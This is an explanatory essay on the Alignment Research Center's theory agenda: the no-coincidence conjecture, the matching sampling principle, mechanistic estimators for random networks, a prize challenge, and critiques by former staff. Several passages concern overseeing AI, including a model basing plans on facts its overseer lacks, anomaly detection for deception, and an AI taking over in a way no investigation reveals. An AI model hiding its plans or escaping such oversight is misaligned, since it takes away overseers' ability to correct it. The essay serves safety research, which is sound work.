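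Dunbar and Aaronson's paper, from October 2025, is about which random neural networks behave enough like random functions for the conjecture to make sense. They consider networks with random weights and n neurons in each layer, and follow how similarly a network treats two different inputs. Let k be the correlation between the values that a neuron receives for the two inputs, across all the possible random weights. With the weights scaled to keep the size of these values steady, the correlation in the next layer is

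C(k) = p₀ + p₁k + p₂k² + …

where the coefficients depend on the activation function, the function that each neuron applies. They are never negative and add up to 1. The first one, p₀, is the square of the function's average output divided by the average of its squared output, for inputs drawn from a standard bell curve.

If the average output isn't zero, p₀ is positive, so even unrelated inputs become correlated. This happens with ReLU, a popular function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Two inputs with a correlation of 0 have a correlation of 0.32 after one layer and 0.49 after two, and the correlation keeps rising towards 1. A deep ReLU network with random weights therefore gives nearly the same output for every input.

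Subtracting 1/√(2π), or about 0.4, from ReLU makes its average zero. A correlation of 0.5 then falls to 0.43 after one layer and 0.36 after two, and eventually shrinks by about 27% per layer. According to the theorem, correlations decay exponentially if and only if the activation function is nonlinear and has an average of zero. The S-shaped function tanh already meets both conditions.

The calculation is exact only for infinitely wide networks. In a real network, errors of order 1/n can build up with depth, and for most activation functions the width has to grow exponentially with the depth to keep them small. The proof also relies on an approximation that ignores even smaller effects of finite width. The paper therefore shows only that the dependence between outputs is polynomially small, whereas for reversible circuits it is exponentially small. This bound is too weak for the argument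 about pairs of inputs, so the estimate of how rare P is in networks remains heuristic.

The paper ends with a version of the conjecture for tanh networks that take n inputs, each −1 or 1, and produce n outputs. A network has P if no input makes all the outputs negative. If the networks behave like random functions, this version is false as written. There are 2ⁿ possible inputs, so on average one would make all the outputs negative, and about 37% of networks would have P, as in ARC's example of the untouched bits. V would have to accept all of these, but the conjecture lets it accept no more than 1% of random networks.

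Aaronson's December version avoids this by using 2n input bits, the same number that are free in ARC's original, which makes P an outrageous coincidence again. The paper leaves open whether the neural-network conjecture is true.

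## What became of the conjecture in ARC's agenda, and how did outsiders judge the agenda?

During 2025 ARC reorganized its research around the new, more practical goal of estimating a neural network's average behaviour at least as well as running the network on random inputs would. The matching sampling principle, which Neyman set out that November in *Competing with sampling*, is ARC's belief that this is possible.

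He imagines developers who have a detector for catastrophic outputs and want to train a model until it almost never sets the detector off. They need to know how often it would, but they can't measure this with random runs if catastrophes are rare. They might, however, be able to see from the detector's structure that it fires only when three conditions hold together, and from the model's structure that the three are independent. If each condition holds one time in a million, the chance of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to find one, whereas about 3 million runs are enough to estimate the probability of each condition separately.

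The figure of 3 million is rough. With a million runs per condition, there is about a 75% chance that at least one of the three never occurs, which would make the final estimate zero. With 100 million runs per condition, the estimate would typically be off by about 17%, and the method would still save an enormous number of runs.

### What the principle requires

The principle covers every architecture M, meaning a type of network or program before anyone fills in its parameters θ. For each architecture there should be an estimator G, and for each θ an explanation π no longer than a fixed multiple of θ's length. Given π and any error tolerance ε, G must meet three conditions:

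- It takes no more time, up to a constant factor, than 1/ε² runs of the network.
- Its squared error is no worse than that of 1/ε² random samples: E_c[(G − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x M_θ(c, x)].
- It is mechanistic.

With ε = 0.01, for example, G can take about as long as running the network 10,000 times. If the network outputs 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, an estimate from 10,000 samples would typically miss the true average by half a percentage point, and G has to be at least as accurate.

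In the formula, x is the random input and c is a randomly chosen context. ARC added c because π could otherwise contain the answer. With c, G has to estimate a different average for each context, and π is too short to list all the averages.

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Loosely, G has to deduce its estimate from the network's structure, without assuming that inputs it hasn't tried behave like those it has. Suppose a crude argument gives an average output of 0, and G then tries 100 of the 2ⁿ possible inputs and gets 1 every time. A sampler would estimate 1, but G should estimate 100/2ⁿ, because no known feature of the network's structure connects those inputs to the rest. If the network does always output 1, ARC believes a short explanation exists, but G can't use it until π supplies it.

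Michael Winer applies the same rule to every component of a network and to anything built from those components. By that standard, the three-condition example isn't fully mechanistic either, because it involves sampling each condition.

Neyman thinks deduction can keep up with sampling because of the no-coincidence idea. Suppose a circuit with 100 input bits outputs 1 only 49% of the time, though a naive argument gives 50%. About 10,000 samples would reveal the gap. If it's too big to be chance, some structure must explain it. Perhaps several gates share inputs, and π can include that fact. Or perhaps only the first 10 bits matter, and 49% of their 1,024 combinations happen to give 1. Then π specifies only those 10 bits, and G uses its running time to check all 1,024 combinations.

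If G has time for only 512 of those cases, it can't do much better than sampling, which is why the principle says only that G can match it. ARC expects that a mechanistic estimator that always matches sampling would easily outperform it on trained networks, because they have much more structure.

The no-coincidence conjecture concerns explanations of one outrageous property, and its verifier only accepts or rejects. The matching sampling principle requires advice that improves a numerical estimate for any network, even one that differs from expectation by only a percentage point. The conjecture's verifier must also withstand misleading advice, since it has to reject 99% of random circuits whatever advice it receives, whereas the principle's estimator, G, can assume its advice is true. Neyman's reason for allowing this assumption is that a training process might try many random networks and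 keep an extremely unlucky one. Someone watching could report this but might have no short way to prove it.

Unlike the conjecture, the principle is not a formal statement, because it uses the word "mechanistic". But ARC can measure partial progress on the principle by picking an architecture and comparing an estimator's errors with those of sampling, while the conjecture has no such test.

The principle still requires explanations for coincidences like property P. Sampling a circuit that has P finds no hits, so it correctly estimates their frequency as zero. An estimator with no information about the circuit's structure would estimate 2⁻ⁿ. To match sampling, the estimator needs advice that accounts for P.

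### Finding the explanation during training

The basic principle, like the conjecture, is only a claim that π exists. ARC's "train and explain" version also requires a way to find it. For any training algorithm T that turns a random seed into a network's parameters, there should be an explaining algorithm E that turns the same seed into π in about the same time. The seed determines the starting weights and the random choices of training data, so E can follow each step of T and build up the explanation as structure appears. The estimates then have to be accurate on average over seeds. If E takes as long as T, training and explaining a network takes twice as long as training alone, which Neyman considers a small sacrifice for avoiding catastrophe.

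Winer thinks watching the training process is necessary because obfuscation could make the finished weights unreadable. The hope is that whenever the model learns a fact, the same fact is added to the advice, so the model can't base a plan on something its overseer doesn't know.

ARC's plan requires it to be involved from the start of a model's training. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, considered a company that might no longer train models from scratch and only train an old one further. As he understood it, this could make the plan unworkable unless the company agreed to start again from scratch.

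### Results for random networks

ARC's clearest successes are with random objects. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (Hilton, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for estimating quantities such as the chance, given k random directions in space, that another random direction lies within 90 degrees of all of them. This chance is the average of a product of k factors, each 1 or 0. The method multiplies in one factor at a time and simplifies the result after each step to keep it from growing exponentially. It also estimates how many assignments satisfy a random logical formula.

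The larger result is for multilayer perceptrons, plain networks in which each layer feeds the next. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (Hilton, 2026) describes an algorithm that estimates the average output of such a network, with random weights, without running it. The algorithm starts from the known distribution of the inputs and calculates summary statistics for each layer from those of the layer before. These statistics, called cumulants, include averages, variances, covariances and more complicated relationships among several neurons. The algorithm drops those that contribute too little to justify the computation they require.

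For a network with n neurons per layer, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε², while ARC's algorithm takes time proportional to n/ε². On networks 256 neurons wide with four hidden layers, the best versions of the algorithm beat sampling at amounts of computation spanning seven orders of magnitude, sometimes using less than a hundredth as much as sampling. Their advantage was even larger for rare events. With about as much computation as N samples take, ARC's algorithm sometimes estimated probabilities a hundred times smaller than 1/N to within 30%.

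The algorithm scales worse with depth than sampling does, so at any fixed depth it is guaranteed to outperform sampling only if the network is wide enough. In the underlying paper, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), ARC also used its estimates to train a small network to imitate another one, which worked, but no better than ordinary training.

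In June 2026 ARC opened the problem to everyone. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (Hilton, Christiano and Wu, 2026) offered at least $100,000 in prizes for better algorithms. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the networks were 256 wide and 32 layers deep in the first phase and 1,024 wide and 16 layers deep in the second, which closed on 17 October.

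One first-phase entrant, skye_nygaard (2026), in *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation*, reported a score 4.2 times better than the sampling reference. The method runs every network on the same fixed set of carefully spaced inputs. It is probably not mechanistic in ARC's sense, because it treats the tested inputs as representative of all the others. A computer can score a method's accuracy, but ARC has to judge whether the method is mechanistic. ARC set aside $30,000 for algorithms that improve its understanding. Under its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines*, ARC makes these awards at its own discretion, with a preference for mechanistic methods.

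These results provide little evidence about the no-coincidence idea, because a network with random weights has no learned structure to point out, so G needs no advice. Hilton compares random networks to the base case of a proof by induction and expects the next step, trained networks, to be much harder. By November 2025 ARC had made partial progress on two-layer networks in which training changes only the second layer. Paul Christiano, who returned in 2026 as ARC's executive director, wrote in the discussion of *Returning to ARC* (2026) that the group couldn't yet explain even the simplest networks. He said that explaining the models in AlgZoo, a collection of tiny trained networks (one has only 432 parameters), would be a huge milestone.

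### The missing example

Winer's June 2026 post for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, gives the fullest recent account of the plan, though he speaks only for himself. ARC would watch for new structure as a model trains, turn that structure into advice, use the advice to estimate the chance of a catastrophe, and train the model to lower that estimate.

ARC still uses the no-coincidence principle in its search for structure. If a trained network behaves very differently from what ARC's estimator for random networks predicts, there must be a structural reason. ARC's best guess is that advice should describe structure by a kind of compression, specifying a narrower family of networks in which the trained one is typical. ARC could then apply its methods for random networks to that family.

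Winer calls many of these thoughts half-baked and blames ARC's lack of a fully understood example. He writes that good toy examples would be a huge win and that continued failure to find them would be a "huge red flag". This is more useful than most defences of the agenda because he names a failure that could happen soon and that outsiders could see.

He is more pessimistic about mechanistic anomaly detection, one of ARC's two original uses for explanations. He can't begin to say how it would work and doubts that anyone else at ARC can, and ARC has mostly set it aside for now.

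### A counterexample from an OpenAI model

ARC also spent about a person-year on the strengthened form of the matching sampling principle, which might have given ARC a formal substitute for the word "mechanistic". In *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, Hilton and colleagues explain that the squared error of sampling with m samples is proportional to 1/m, so the errors for m = 1, 2, 3 and so on add up to infinity. ARC conjectured that some mechanistic estimator always achieves a finite total, which requires only a slight (logarithmic) improvement on sampling. ARC had hoped that researchers or AI systems could then search for estimators with this purely formal property.

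ARC found such estimators for several problems, including random logical formulas. The OpenAI model found its counterexample just as ARC was about to release this work, and ARC verified the counterexample in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The counterexample refutes only a version of the conjecture that limits an estimator's number of lookups rather than its total computing time. Refuting the main version may require assuming that certain problems are hard to compute, but ARC considers that version very likely false too.

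The counterexample does not refute the no-coincidence conjecture or the matching sampling principle itself, which requires only that a method do as well as sampling. ARC calls the counterexample a small negative update on the agenda as a whole.

It is more critical of its own choice of problem. It calls the choice a "strategic mistake" even given what it knew then, because it says it should have foreseen that AI would soon have a good chance of solving such a formal problem. It has since moved effort to conceptual work, writing and infrastructure.

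ARC's word "small" seems right as a description of the effect on whether the principle is true, but the practical loss may be larger, because AI systems are much better at formal problems than informal ones and ARC still has no formal version of its central problem to give them. The substitute would have been imperfect even without the counterexample, because some methods that run a network on evenly spread inputs also beat sampling in this way without being mechanistic.

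### Judgements from former colleagues and readers

The most detailed criticism of the agenda comes from people who have worked at ARC. Dmitry Vaintrob spent about three months there in the spring of 2024 and left thinking that the group advertised a bold claim and retreated to a modest one when challenged, a tactic known as a motte-and-bailey. The bold claim was that a single formal language could combine simple statistical guesses with proofs, and the modest one was that such guesses often work in mathematics. He thought that ARC's examples, such as twin primes, gave no reason to expect such a language.

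He changed his mind in early 2025, after a conversation with Scott Aaronson. He had been missing the no-coincidence principle. A circuit that always outputs 0 may be searching for exceptions to a theorem, in which case the reason for its behaviour is a proof of the theorem. Another may output 1 only if a thoroughly scrambled 100-bit number comes out as all zeros, in which case the reason is statistical. A complete account of surprising behaviour has to allow both kinds of reason.

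Vaintrob still expects any sufficiently ambitious version of the principle to be false or unprovable, because of Gödel's theorems or cryptography. He also thought that ARC lacked results exciting enough to show that the field was productive, and he advised it to spend less time on universal questions and more on particular systems. ARC's work on random networks since then looks a lot like what he recommended, though the matching sampling principle is still a universal claim.

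Matolcsi ended up far more pessimistic. He doubts the no-coincidence principle, which he calls the cornerstone of the agenda. His most worrying potential counterexample is the Hadamard conjecture, which concerns square grids of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. The conjecture is that such grids exist for every size divisible by 4. If you treat the pairs of rows as independent, you would expect essentially none from size 16 up, yet mathematicians have built them at one size after another. He and his colleagues couldn't find a simple reason why they should always exist. ARC is therefore more or less committed to saying that the Hadamard conjecture is false or that everyone has missed the explanation, which he considers an awkward foundation for an alignment agenda.

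His biggest worry, though, is brute facts, which are accepted without explanation. ARC has to accept some, such as that "Obama" usually follows "Barack". If it also accepts "the model behaves nicely when asked" as a brute fact, its explanations are useless for safety. But it can't try to explain everything either. A model might have learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without connecting the two, and an explainer that tried to rediscover gravity could use up its budget before it reached any deception.

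ARC replied in 2026, in the discussion of the same post, that it had changed its view. It now aims to explain everything in a purely computational system, and it treats facts as brute only when they describe an unknown source of data. The value of a queen in chess, for example, no longer counts as brute, because it follows from the rules and the players. ARC leaves unimportant details to G, which can work out more of them as its computing time grows. The new position is cleaner, and ARC says it is easier to falsify. It also makes trained networks harder to explain, and ARC hasn't explained any of them this way. Matolcsi answered that he was no longer close enough to the work to engage.

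Matolcsi is blunter in *David Matolcsi's Shortform*, where he writes that either the agenda is fundamentally unsound or he failed to grasp its basics in more than a year of trying. He says friends who knew nothing about the work could stump him within minutes by asking what it means for an argument to explain a behaviour. A colleague at the time disagreed, saying that his objections concerned finer details, which you would have to examine to tell whether the objections were fatal.

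Matolcsi also points out that in ARC's paper on estimating low probabilities in language models, the method inspired by ARC's own ideas did worse than the baseline. The better 2026 results on rare events are for random networks, so they don't reverse that finding. ARC supported him in writing his critique and recommended it in its blog post *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*.

A different objection, from a reader of Christiano's announcement, would apply even if ARC could explain every network. The reader argued that whether an action is aligned depends on what people meant, what they were mistaken about and who else is affected, and that none of this is in the model's weights. Christiano had told another reader that he would use an estimator to find the probability that something would look horribly wrong if he investigated an incident. This approach leaves the judgement to people, but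 he concedes that it fails if an AI takes over in a way that no investigation would reveal.

Matolcsi gives the ambitious agenda about a 0% chance of working, and says ARC's researchers usually gave it 10–20%. He is nervous about sounding overconfident, but says that if he raised his figure for that reason alone, the stakes would oblige him to go back to ARC. Christiano puts the chance at about 10%. He thinks the part of the agenda that comes from the no-coincidence principle, that all computational phenomena have good explanations, is very likely true. He gives less than even odds to the other part, that explaining what a network does is not much harder than training it to do it. If ARC is going to fail, he sees a significant chance that it will find out within 6 to 12 months.
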